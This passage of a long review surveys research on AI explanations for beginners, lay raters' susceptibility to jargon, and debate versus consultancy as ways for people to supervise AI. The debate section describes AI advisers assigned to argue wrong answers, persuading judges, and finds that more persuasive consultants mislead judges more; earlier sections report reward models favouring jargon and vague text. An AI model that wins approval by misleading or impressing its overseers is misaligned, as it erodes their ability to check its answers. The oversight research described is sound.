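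The graduates complained that the explanations told them too little. One psychology graduate called GPT-4's account of sleep common knowledge. Overestimating the audience would not cause this problem. The choice of questions probably contributed, because the researchers had removed specialised ones, and a physicist would learn little from a short answer about day and night. However, the web explanations answered the same kind of question and did better.

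This study used only explanations that the first group of raters had placed at the intended level, which favoured GPT-4. Nobody tested whether the learners' new concepts were correct or whether the learners could use them.

Between November 2025 and January 2026, *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose* (2026) tested how models newer than GPT-4, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, changed an answer when the requested complexity changed. GPT-5.1 moved the length in the right direction every time on all three steps between levels. It moved the amount of jargon in the right direction for 93% of questions on one step, but for only 44% and 36% on the other two. Newer models evidently adjust length reliably, but length is a poor guide to whether a reader will know the words.

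Readers still have trouble recognising text written for beginners. In *Mind the Prompt* (2026), participants guessed the intended audience of model-written explanations of task plans. In a construction example, they guessed correctly for 55% of the explanations written for experts in the field and 37% of those written for non-experts.

### High marks from LLM judges, no gain for learners

*Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could use what an explanation taught them. The title is an older term for a system whose explanations help people do better on new problems than they would by learning on their own.

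Participants saw a diagram of an electrical circuit with one faulty gate and chose the first test to run. The best test divides the possible faults as evenly as it can. With eight suspect gates, a test that splits them four and four always leaves four, but one that splits them one and seven may leave seven. If all eight are equally likely to be faulty, the first test gives 1 bit of information and the second about 0.54 bits on average. The researchers scored each choice by the information it would give on average, from 0 for a useless test to 1 for the best available one. Participants then tried the same strategy on two related problems, finding a clog in a system of water pipes and finding a number in an ordered list.

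A program learned the strategy as formal rules, and language models turned the rules into prose explanations for people without a technical background. Three LLM judges scored the explanations on qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy, depth and level of detail, and preferred them to the output of simpler prompting. On two other tasks, the judges also preferred explanations produced this way to hand-written templates, although those templates had helped people learn in earlier studies.

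The researchers read the top-scoring quarter of the explanations themselves before choosing which to show. For one of the three things they wanted to teach, they found that other high-scoring explanations were wrong because they ignored the circuit's structure.

The researchers recruited 150 people and excluded six for taking too long, leaving 144. Forty learned from practice and feedback alone, 62 also read the generated explanations, and 42 read short ones written by experts instead. The pre-registered tests found no significant difference between the groups on any of the three problems. With groups this small, the trial could have missed a modest benefit.

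The expert-written texts seemed to help some learners. Among the 56 people who had done well on their first trial, those who read the expert texts scored about one standard deviation higher on circuits than either of the other groups. Further splits by reading time showed similar advantages on the other two problems. These analyses were exploratory, and dividing 144 people in several ways makes a chance result more likely. The p-values were also mostly just under .05, so the finding should be tested in a new trial.

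Ai and colleagues think the generated explanations were too complex for the task. The experts had stated the central rule briefly, while the models wrote longer and more structured text. This is plausible, but the texts also differed in authorship and content, and the trial could not separate the effects of these differences from the effect of length. The expert texts also served as the judges' reference answers, so the study doesn't directly show that the judges preferred the generated text to the text that helped.

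Human raters might not have done better than the LLM judges. Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026), in *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, compared 14 LLM judges with 216 people who rated explanations of film recommendations. The LLMs and the people ranked the explanations in a moderately similar order, though their scores often differed, and neither group reliably noticed false statements.

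### Estimating what students find hard

An explanation can fail even if its writer has judged the reader correctly, so it helps to test that judgment separately. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, gave 21 language models more than 4,000 exam questions with the correct answers and asked how hard each would be for people. They compared the estimates with difficulty ratings based on real students' results. The table shows Spearman correlations, which measure how closely two rankings agree. A value of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation.

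| Model | Medical licensing | English reading | SAT verbal | SAT maths | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Llama2-7B | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| All 21 models | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.28 |

The models were poor at telling hard questions from easy ones, and the more advanced models also tended to underestimate how hard questions were. On the medical exam, over 90% of the models could solve 70% of the questions in the third that students found hardest.

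Li and colleagues then told the models to act as weak, average or strong students. This usually changed the models' accuracy on the questions by less than one percentage point. As a weak student, GPT-5 still got 91.4% of the SAT maths questions right, compared with 92.4% without the role.

The student roles had erratic effects on the difficulty estimates. Averaging the estimates from the different prompts raised GPT-5's correlation from 0.34 to 0.47, but the researchers attribute this to random errors cancelling out. They deliberately put little detail about each kind of student in the prompts and no examples of real mistakes. Adding both might have helped more.

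The researchers call this pattern the curse of knowledge, but knowing less clearly did not help models estimate difficulty, as it should have if knowing the answers were the problem. Llama2-7B answered only 43% of the questions correctly, averaged over the exams, and its estimates were almost unrelated to real difficulty. GPT-4.1 answered 91% correctly and made the best estimates. GPT-5, the most capable model, answered even more questions correctly but made worse estimates than GPT-4.1.

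The estimates were also only weakly related to the models' own mistakes. When comparing a question it got wrong with one it got right, a model rated the one it got wrong as harder about 56% of the time on average, where chance is 50%. GPT-5 reached 67%. People who judge difficulty from their own experience would show a stronger link. The models' estimates may reflect an assumption that students are generally capable, but they don't seem to be based on which questions the models themselves got right or wrong.

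No teachers made the same estimates, so the study cannot show whether models are worse at this than human experts.

### Characters that use what they should not know

*The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) examined models that speak as characters in games and simulations. In one scene, two mechanics talk in Spanish about a mirror hidden in a warehouse, while a character who does not know Spanish listens nearby. A companion then asks the character what the mechanics said. The model can translate the Spanish sentence in its input, but the character should not be able to answer.

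Each of the 480 scenes had a twin that differed only in the hidden fact. Zhang counted how often a reply used its own scene's fact and subtracted how often it used the twin's, which removes lucky guesses. Across 11 open-weight models (which anyone can download), the difference was 67 percentage points for speech in a language the character did not know and 72 points for speech the character could not hear.

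Most of these models could identify what the character had perceived. When Zhang asked separately about the language barrier, 10 of the 11 answered correctly for at least 87% of scenes. On scenes where a model answered correctly, it still leaked the fact at a rate of 68 points.

Five of six proprietary models rarely leaked, scoring 9 points or lower in the main tests. The sixth, Claude Sonnet 5.5, scored 26 when the scene listed the character's languages, but only 3 with more reasoning. Small changes to the input could also increase leakage. Changing only the layout of the scene data raised the score of Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight model, from 0 to 62 points for unheard speech. A combination of four changes raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 0 to 21.

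Zhang suggests that the models learned this from fiction, which often tells readers things the characters missed. Consistent with this, models asked to write the character's line as the scene's author leaked almost as much as models playing the character.

Removing from the input everything the character couldn't perceive stopped the leaks completely. This doesn't work for explanations, because a model can't explain the lease without seeing it.

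### Whether models have the curse of knowledge

People with the curse of knowledge overestimate what others know, as the tappers did when they expected listeners to recognise their tunes. Zhang's models mostly estimated correctly what the character knew but failed to act on it, which is closer to a failure to hold knowledge back. As a result, the character says too much, whereas an explainer who overestimates the reader leaves out something the reader needs.

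A paper in the proceedings of the *2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2026) tested models for the bias directly, using stories about characters with false beliefs about where an object was. GPT-5 made almost no errors and showed no sign of the bias. GPT-4o did better when it knew where the object was, although the bias should have made it do worse. GPT-4o-mini ignored the characters' beliefs and answered according to the object's real location. People do not reliably show the bias in such stories either, so these results are weak evidence about harder judgments, such as which step of a proof will confuse a student.

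"Curse of knowledge" therefore reasonably describes what some models do, particularly when they underestimate the difficulty of exam questions. It is not yet an established explanation, because none of these studies shows that having the answer makes a model's estimates of other people less accurate. The experiment with nearly identical pictures showed this for humans by asking the same students for predictions with and without the answer. An equivalent test would give a model puzzles it cannot solve on its own and compare its estimates of their difficulty before and after it sees the solutions.

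### Three causes, and how to tell them apart

A model might write badly for beginners because it cannot represent what a beginner doesn't know, because the prompt says too little about the reader, or because training rewarded text that looks thorough. These causes would need different remedies, since a better prompt can fix only the second.

The evidence on what models represent about their users is disputed. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) trained simple classifiers to predict a user's education and other attributes from the internal states of Llama-2-Chat, with high accuracy. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reanalysed the results and found that the wording of the conversations already revealed much of this information. It concludes that the published accuracies cannot establish whether the model represents its user.

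A model that has accurate information about its user may not use it when writing an explanation. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that a model writes more complex text for a user it represents as an expert, and measures complexity with readability formulas. These formulas can detect a change in style, but finding out whether the simpler text includes what a novice needs requires testing it with readers.

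Some evidence suggests that training encourages long, vague and jargon-heavy answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects findings that people who compare answers tend to choose the longer one, and that training on their choices greatly amplifies this tendency. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models, the programs that score answers during training, favoured jargon and vague statements more than people did.

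*One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that some newer reward models, trained on data meant to remove the bias toward long answers, score short wrong answers higher than correct ones. None of this research tests whether changing the reward would produce explanations that beginners understand better.

The main studies in this section can separate some of the causes, but none of them varies the training.

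| Study | What the prompt says about the reader, student or character | Judgment of that person measured separately from the text |
|---|---|---|
| Joshi and colleagues | level of education, in a sentence or two | no |
| Ai and colleagues | no technical background | no |
| Li and colleagues | weak, average or strong student, in some runs | yes |
| Zhang | what the character can perceive, stated in several ways | yes |

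Joshi and colleagues named the reader in their prompts, so GPT-4's mismatches cannot be explained by the lack of any description of the reader, though the description might have had too little detail. Their design does not show whether GPT-4 misjudged its readers or judged them correctly and wrote in its usual style anyway. Ai and colleagues' design has the same problem.

Li and colleagues asked only for difficulty ratings, so a habit of writing long answers probably didn't cause the errors. Their results are the best evidence here that models have trouble judging less knowledgeable people, but the descriptions of the students were short, and it is unclear how much fuller ones would help. Zhang's design separates judging from writing most clearly, but it uses a fictional character rather than a reader who needs an explanation.

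To test all three causes, researchers could give a model no description of the reader, the reader's level of education, or a list of what the reader knows and gets wrong. They would ask the model what the reader will find hard, have it write the explanation, and then test real readers on new problems. If the model still predicted the difficulties poorly with the full list, the problem would be in how it represents the reader. If its predictions and the readers' results both improved with the list, the shorter prompts had left out information the model needed.

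If the judgment was good but the explanation still failed, training might be the cause. To test this, the researchers could train two copies of the model, rewarding one for explanations that raters prefer and the other for explanations that help readers solve the new problems.

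## Laypeople rating scientific explanations that contain jargon

Rewarding a model for the explanations that raters prefer improves its explanations only if raters can recognise the better ones. Lay raters often have to judge sentences containing words they do not know. In *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, Cruz and Lombrozo (2025) examined how they do this in nine experiments with 6,698 online participants. The participants could see the whole text and lacked only the expertise to assess it. The researchers preregistered every experiment, recording their predictions and planned analyses before collecting the data.

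### Sparks from crushed candy

Some hard candy gives off light when it breaks. One explanation in the study read "Because candy is crushed, this can result in visible light", which is circular because it only restates what it is supposed to explain.

The researchers put jargon into the explanation in two ways. In the added version, they inserted "and charged leptons collide" after the mention of crushing and described the light as "in the form of electromagnetic waves". In the replacement version, jargon replaced ordinary words, as in "Because charged leptons collide, visible electromagnetic waves can be released". Leptons are a family of particles that includes the electron, and visible light is an electromagnetic wave. Neither version explains why crushing candy would make particles collide, or why the collisions would produce light.

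In the complete explanation, crushing hard sugar creates static electricity, which discharges energy that the candy can absorb and emit again as visible light. The researchers also wrote "minimal" explanations, which gave only part of the mechanism.

Each participant read three explanations: one about candy, one about the crystals that form in wine, and one about a supposed link between scented candles and bladder cancer. One was plain, one had added jargon, and one had replacement jargon, with the versions randomly matched to the topics. Participants rated how satisfying and how comprehensible each explanation was, from 1 to 7. About 730 people read circular explanations, a second group of about the same size read minimal ones, and a third read complete ones. The table shows how many points jargon added to or subtracted from the plain version's ratings.

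| Explanation | Satisfaction, added jargon | Satisfaction, replacement jargon | Comprehensibility, added jargon | Comprehensibility, replacement jargon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular (Study 1A) | +0.68 | +0.40 | −0.10 (not significant) | −0.48 |
| Minimal (Study 1B) | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.31 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Complete (Study 1C) | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.39 | −0.55 | −0.83 |

Jargon made only the circular explanations more satisfying. Replacing plain wording with jargon raised satisfaction with them by 0.40 points, and extra length cannot account for this gain because the two versions were about equally long. People found the explanations with jargon harder to understand in every comparison except one. Adding jargon to circular explanations made no clear difference to how easy they were to understand, but it raised satisfaction the most.

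Jargon had a modest effect, accounting for about 2% of the variation in satisfaction with circular explanations, because ratings differed widely between people and between topics. Complete explanations also had a much higher baseline rating than circular ones (4.40 against 2.81), and adding jargon to the circular ones closed less than half of that gap.

These results help reconcile two lines of earlier research, both of which were right about the cases they studied. Psychologists had usually added jargon to poor explanations and found that it made them more satisfying, while researchers in science communication had usually replaced ordinary words with jargon in fairly complete explanations and found that it made them harder to understand.

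### Why an unfamiliar word can satisfy a reader

Cruz and Lombrozo propose that readers assume the jargon fills a gap. Someone who reads the plain candy explanation notices that a step is missing between the crushing and the light. The jargon version has "charged leptons collide" where that step should be. She does not know what a lepton is, but she assumes that the collision connects the crushing to the light. The gap now seems smaller, so she is more satisfied, although she could not explain the light any better. If the explanation already gives every step, the jargon has no gap to fill and only adds a difficult phrase.

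To test this, the researchers asked 1,014 people how much an explanation had gaps, meaning that it lacked information needed for a complete account. They used the three original topics and two new ones: cities and climate change, and food waste and greenhouse gases. Adding jargon raised satisfaction with circular explanations by 0.80 points and made them seem to have fewer gaps. It made no clear difference to satisfaction with complete explanations (−0.04).

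They then used mediation analysis to estimate how much of jargon's effect on satisfaction passed through an intermediate factor, the perception of gaps. In a later experiment in the series, which used invented social media posts, jargon lowered the rating for gaps by 0.44 points, and each extra point on that rating went with 0.65 points less satisfaction. Multiplying −0.44 by −0.65 gives a gain in satisfaction of 0.29 points through perceived gaps, which accounted for all of jargon's effect. In the experiment with 1,014 people, jargon raised satisfaction by 0.48 points through perceived gaps and by 0.37 points in other ways, so gaps accounted for a little over half of the effect.

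The analysis cannot establish whether readers perceived gaps before they decided how satisfying an explanation was. The researchers assigned jargon at random, but they could not assign the perception of gaps, and people rated gaps and satisfaction one after the other. If people who liked an explanation for an unrelated reason then reported fewer gaps in it, the analysis would have given much the same result.

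Readers might also have been more satisfied because they partly understood the jargon. To rule this out, the researchers scrambled the letters of the technical terms in an experiment with 509 people. "Hydrolysis and acidogenesis", two processes in rotting food, became "dryholysis and egenacidosis". The scrambled words still raised satisfaction and lowered the rating for gaps.

The social media experiment, with 1,012 people, was stricter. The researchers removed familiar words that might have given a clue, so "base excision repair", a process by which cells mend DNA, became "bensatonicity". They also dropped a question about how much jargon the text contained, which could have drawn attention to the jargon in the earlier experiments. Each person rated only one post, and those whose post contained the invented words were again more satisfied, although they cannot have learned anything about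 candy or cancer from meaningless words.

Jargon made the writer seem more expert in both circular and complete explanations, but it raised satisfaction only with the circular ones. The simpler account, that people are more satisfied with explanations from writers who sound like experts, therefore can't explain the pattern on its own.

The writer's perceived expertise could still contribute to the ratings. Jargon raised perceived expertise more for circular explanations than for complete ones, and readers who have a complete explanation can judge the mechanism itself. Readers who rely on the writer's apparent expertise only when they have little else to judge would give similar ratings. This account is hard to separate fully from one in which readers assume that a term like "bensatonicity" fills a gap in the explanation, because they would have little reason to assume so unless they thought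 the writer knew the subject.

### Irrelevant neuroscience

The best-known earlier experiments on this effect are in *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, by Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008). They gave people descriptions of psychological findings, each with a good or a circular explanation, and with or without irrelevant neuroscience. For one finding, the curse of knowledge, the good explanation was that people have trouble switching to another person's point of view, and the circular one was that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know. The neuroscience versions added that, according to brain scans, the curse happens because of circuits in the frontal lobe. The neuroscience made circular explanations more satisfying to 81 novices and 22 students in a neuroscience class, but not to 48 experts. The experts were less satisfied with good explanations when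 they included the neuroscience.

The effect on less expert readers has held up, though it is small. *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) cites a meta-analysis of 60 experiments that found a mild effect in laypeople. In the paper's own online experiment with 430 people, adding neuroscience to explanations raised ratings mostly among those with less expertise.

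However, they found no significant sign that it helped circular explanations more than good ones, a difference the gap-filling account predicts. Their sample was less than half the size they had planned, so they could have missed it. A sentence about brain scans may also work partly by adding prestige, which can help good explanations too. The evidence for gap-filling is stronger when technical terms appear where a mechanism should be.

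### Making raters notice the gap

Cruz and Lombrozo borrowed two ways of correcting inflated ratings from research on the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to think they understand how things work in more detail than they do. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes a study in which Rozenblit and Keil (2002) asked people to rate their understanding of 48 items, such as zippers and can openers. Their ratings fell after they wrote step-by-step explanations of four of the items. Participants overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

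The first correction, tested in Study 3A, was a follow-up question. After rating an explanation, 1,026 people spent at least 30 seconds answering a question about the mechanism, then rated the same explanation again. For the candles, they had to explain how dangerous chemicals change the way cells replicate. The answer was in the complete explanation but not in the circular one.

The question reduced the advantage of jargon in circular explanations by 0.41 points, from about 0.95 to 0.55. The average satisfaction ratings below are calculated from Cruz and Lombrozo's published coefficients.

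| Explanation | Before the question | After the question |
|---|---|---|
| Circular, plain | 2.86 | 3.05 |
| Circular, with jargon | 3.82 | 3.59 |
| Complete, plain | 4.29 | 4.24 |
| Complete, with jargon | 4.50 | 4.29 |

Almost half of the reduction came from higher ratings for the plain circular explanations, although those explanations were no better than before. Satisfaction with jargon-filled explanations fell by about 0.2 points whether they were circular or complete. Among explanations with jargon, the complete ones scored 0.68 points above the circular ones before the question and 0.70 points above afterwards. The question made people less impressed by jargon, but apparently no better at telling a complete explanation from a circular one. Cruz and Lombrozo analysed the two kinds of explanation separately and did not test this comparison.

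People also reported more gaps in the complete explanations after answering the question, even though those explanations contained the answer. Perhaps having to explain anything makes people less confident in general. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* supports this possibility, since people who tried to explain how a zipper works then reported knowing less about how snow forms.

The second correction was to have people write their own explanations. In Study 3B, 512 people rated four circular explanations, two with jargon and two without. They then explained each phenomenon in their own words and rated the originals again. Satisfaction fell by 0.42 points for the explanations with jargon and rose by 0.13 for those without, which cut the advantage of jargon from about 1.1 points to about 0.5.

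This corrected the ratings more than the follow-up question did, but the experiment included no complete explanations, so we don't know whether good ones would keep their ratings. Neither experiment had a group that just rated the explanations twice, so the ratings might have moved closer together anyway.

The corrections also require different materials. Cruz and Lombrozo could write good follow-up questions because they had the complete explanations, but someone who has only a model's circular answer may not know which step to ask about. Raters need only the original question to write their own explanation, although this takes longer than giving a score.

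### Predicting how good one's own explanation will be

The people in Study 3B predicted, before and after writing their explanation, how good another person would think it was. In Study 4, 421 new participants rated these explanations. The writers had underestimated their explanations in every condition, although Cruz and Lombrozo had expected those who had read jargon to overestimate theirs.

The differences between conditions still suggest that jargon misled people about what they could explain. Only 22% of the explanations people wrote after reading jargon contained jargon. The table compares explanations written after reading jargon with those written after reading plain text, in points on the seven-point scale.

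| What people wrote after reading jargon | Advantage they expected before writing | Advantage they expected after writing | Advantage the new raters gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| An explanation with jargon | 1.10 | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| An explanation without jargon | 0.79 | 0.16 | 0.14 (not significant) |

People who failed to reproduce the jargon in their own explanations had expected a clear advantage from having read it, but new raters saw almost none. After these people tried to write the explanation, their expectations came close to the raters' view. People who kept the jargon did get higher ratings, perhaps because it impressed the raters or because better writers were more likely to remember it.

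The researchers also checked whether people could predict which of their explanations others would rate highly. Among those who lost the jargon, the correlation between predictions and raters' scores was 0.06 before writing and 0.16 afterwards. For explanations based on plain text, it rose from 0.15 to 0.30. Writing improved the predictions in both cases, but they were still poor.

The researchers had not committed to these exploratory analyses in advance. The analyses left out 138 of the 512 writers, including many who refused to answer or said they did not know. Some of those people may have discovered when they started writing that they could explain nothing, which would make their earlier predictions the most mistaken.

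### When trusting an unfamiliar term is reasonable

Readers who assume that a technical term fills a gap in an explanation are often right. Base excision repair is a real process, and a biologist who mentions it could usually explain how damage to it might lead to cancer. Cruz and Lombrozo suggest that readers may treat a term as a placeholder for knowledge that experts have, much as a patient accepts the name of a drug without knowing its chemistry. In several of the experiments, jargon also made people more inclined to consult an expert before deciding whether an explanation was true, which is sensible when they cannot assess it themselves.

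The inference fails when the term is real but explains nothing. Suppose the chatbot tells the tenant that she may sublet because the alienation covenant in her lease permits it. An alienation covenant is the part of a lease that governs transfers and subletting, so the explanation amounts to "you may sublet because the lease allows subletting". A lawyer would see this at once, but the tenant could mistake the unfamiliar phrase for a reason.

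No AI system wrote the explanations in these experiments. The researchers wrote most of them, participants wrote those in Study 4, and the researchers excluded participants whose text had obviously come from a language model. People may trust technical terms from a chatbot more or less than the same terms in an unsigned paragraph. A chatbot's answers may also be longer and more fluent than the one or two sentences that most participants read.

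Cruz and Lombrozo suspect that language models could learn to use jargon because people respond well to it. This is plausible given the earlier finding that reward models favour jargon more than people do. A biologist normally mentions base excision repair because it is part of the mechanism she has in mind. If a model mentions it because raters rewarded similar answers, the term is weaker evidence that the explanation is based on a mechanism, and a lay reader can't tell the difference from the text.

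## Judges who cannot see the text the question is about

Researchers who study how people could supervise AI systems have set up the reverse of the jargon experiments. Their raters, whom they call judges, could easily understand the source material but cannot see it.

The judge must choose between a right and a wrong answer to a question about a long story she has not read. In consultancy, a single adviser who has read the story argues for one of the answers. The experimenters assign the adviser the wrong answer half the time, and the judge doesn't know when. In debate, two advisers who have read the story argue for opposite answers. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than the people checking them. The method relies on lying being harder than refuting a lie.

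### How a debate works

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) uses reading comprehension questions from a collection called QuALITY. The questions were about old science fiction stories averaging about 28,000 characters, so judges could not answer from general knowledge. The researchers chose questions that careful readers got right but most people got wrong after 45 seconds with the story.

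In an invented example, two debaters argue over why a pilot called Mara turned back from a mining colony. Answer A is that she feared an infection there, and answer B is that her base ordered her home. The judge first writes down how likely she thinks each answer is, probably 50% each. The debaters then write opening statements at the same time, so neither can see the other's. Each statement can have up to 750 characters, of which up to 250 can be quotations from the story. The software highlights genuine quotations, so the judge knows those words appear in the story. Debater B quotes a message on Mara's screen, "Return to base at once." Debater A quotes a passage in which Mara stares at the sick miners.

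The judge now thinks there is a 75% chance that B is right. She can stop here or accept a small penalty for another round, and she continues. Debater A then quotes a line from a later page, "Mara had typed the order herself", and the judge raises A's chance to 85%.

A judge's score is the base-2 logarithm of the probability she gives to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. If she gives A 85% after one extra round and A is right, she gets −0.28 (log₂ 0.85 − 0.05). If she had stopped before that round with 25% on A, she would have got −2. The researchers ranked judges by their average score, which rewarded them for giving honest probabilities and for stopping when another round was unlikely to tell them much.

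In consultancy, an adviser arguing for B could accurately quote the message on the screen and leave out the forgery. As with clause 22 in the lease, the judge doesn't know the forged order exists and would have to think to ask whether the message was real. The consultant gets twice as much space as each debater, so the judge can see as much text per round in consultancy as in debate.

### The experiments with hidden stories

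Michael and colleagues collected 413 sessions in 2023, with 19 people acting as both advisers and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on New York University's debate team. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates between humans and 74% of consultancies with a human adviser (p = .04). According to the researchers, this was the first demonstration that debate helps judges find the truth on a realistic task. They estimated that judges could reach at most about 92.5% accuracy, because the debaters, who had read the stories, thought some of the official answers were doubtful or wrong.

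Judges chose the wrong answer in 16% of the human debates, but they believed 40% of the human consultants who argued for a wrong answer. The consultants quoted slightly more of the story per round than the debaters did, so a shortage of quotations does not explain why judges erred more often with consultants.

When GPT-4 was the adviser, judges' accuracy was 78% with debate and 80% with consultancy, which is not a significant difference. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much new material as the human advisers and often repeated itself. Judges believed it 13% of the time when it argued for a wrong answer and 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. The 13% rate is probably due more to GPT-4's weak arguments than to the judges' skill, since similar judges did much worse against human consultants.

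The comparison between debate and consultancy may be confounded, because the team added consultancy in June and AI advisers in July, and the mix of participants changed during the study. They checked the result with partial controls, but a difference with p = .04 leaves little room for bias from these changes.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) repeated the design with AI advisers throughout. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a second model picked the most persuasive one. Each debate lasted three rounds. A program checked every quotation against the story and marked it verified or unverified, and the researchers told judges to trust only the verified ones. The researchers also measured how well judges did with no help and how well AI judges did with the whole story.

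| Judges and advisers | No help | Consultancy | Debate | With the full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human judges, human advisers (Michael and colleagues) | not measured | 74% | 84% | 92.5% (estimate) |
| Human judges, GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | not measured | 80% | 78% | 92.5% (estimate) |
| Human judges, GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | 60% | 78% | 88% | 89% (earlier readers) |
| AI judges, GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% (measured) |

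The accuracy figure for humans with the full text comes from the people who tested the questions when QuALITY was created. It is probably too low for the questions used here, because Khan and colleagues kept only those that every careful reader had answered correctly. Even so, debate raised human judges' accuracy most of the way from the level of guessing to that of people who had read the story. Letting judges question the debaters did not change the judges' accuracy.

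The researchers also varied how persuasive the advisers were. More persuasive debaters made AI judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. Selecting for persuasiveness helped debaters arguing for the right answer more than those arguing for the wrong one, but it helped consultants more when they argued for the wrong answer. This matters for training because a model trained on one uninformed reader's approval is in much the same position as a consultant.

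The models in these two experiments are several generations old, so the results are better evidence about the two formats than about how well current models argue or deceive.

### Judges who already have an opinion

Judges often already have opinions about public questions, unlike questions about a story they have never read. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 34 people with mainstream views about the pandemic and 34 sceptics to judge claims about COVID-19, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical masks. Each judge said whether a claim was true, went through three rounds with one or two advisers, and then answered again. The advisers were copies of GPT-4o with reference sources to cite.

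Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy barely changed it, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Judges with mainstream views were about 15 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. For sceptics, the difference was under 5 points and could be due to chance.

Average accuracy changed little after consultancy, but the lone adviser influenced people more than that change suggests. The table is calculated from the published counts for the 448 consultancy sessions.

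| | Before the advice | After the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Judges who agreed with a right adviser | 62% | 84% |
| Judges who agreed with a wrong adviser (false acceptance) | 39% | 63% |
| Discrimination | 23 points | 21 points |

The adviser persuaded about as many people when it was wrong as when it was right. As in the invented example at the start of this reference, people accepted the advice more often but got no better at telling good advice from bad.

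### A gap in capability instead of a hidden text

Once somebody quotes the right line from a story, the judge can understand it as well as the adviser does. A gap in capability is harder to close. Suppose the chatbot tells the tenant that clause 22 has no effect because a statute overrides it. She could read both the clause and the statute and still not know whether the argument is correct, because she lacks the skill to apply them. If the argument were wrong, an opponent would have to explain the mistake in terms she could follow, since quoting more of either text would not help.

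In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues tested debate without a hidden text. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about. The judges were either people with no expertise in the subject or AI models that generally score lower than Opus 4.5 on benchmarks.

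The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false general belief about the topic. For instance, someone who thinks supersonic aircraft have never existed will probably believe the false statement in one pair, that US policy in the 1970s dealt only with exploratory research, rather than the true one, that the policy restricted an existing market.

Human judges chose the right statement 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% afterwards (p = .028). With consultancy, accuracy did not clearly change (51.3% before and 48.8% afterwards). The debate group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve, and the two groups ended only about nine points apart. Accuracy after a debate was also far below the 88% in the story experiment. The researchers wrote the statements themselves, and no specialists verified them.

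The results for AI judges were more mixed than the title suggests. When the prompt assigned the judges no beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that was not quite significant, and that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. When the prompt assigned the judges a true or false belief about the topic, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved significantly with debate, but Claude Sonnet 4 did not. In the COVID-19 study, AI judges had also done better with debate than with consultancy.

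Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge missing information and less when it has to change an existing belief. Most of the AI judges probably knew the relevant facts from their training, which would explain why they scored high at the start and had little room to improve. The human judges had false beliefs but probably knew few of the facts, so they could still have learned something new from the debates. If so, the human result is closer to the hidden-text experiments than it first appears.

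Earlier work that Carro and colleagues review also has mixed results. Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that short debates did not help judges answer QuALITY questions. Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that when no text was hidden from the judge, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. Elasky and colleagues found in 2026 that debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

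Combining several people's judgments raised accuracy further. When the researchers weighted each person's vote by confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 were not significantly more accurate than panels of three, as one would expect if the copies tend to make the same mistakes.

### Advisers who are usually right

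In consultancy, the experimenters make the adviser wrong half the time, so a judge who always agreed with the adviser would be right half the time. Real chatbots are right more often than that on many questions, so always accepting their answers can be hard to beat. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, compared people with this strategy in two experiments. They told the participants that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

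In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions covering contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They gave a first answer, questioned a GPT model from 2023 for as long as they liked, and answered again. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's own answer was right for three of the four. Half the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers before questioning it.

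People were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after talking to the model. The 71% was significantly lower than the 75% they would have scored by always accepting the model's answer. Reading both arguments did not significantly improve overall accuracy. It seemed to help when the model was wrong, but the researchers had not planned that analysis in advance.

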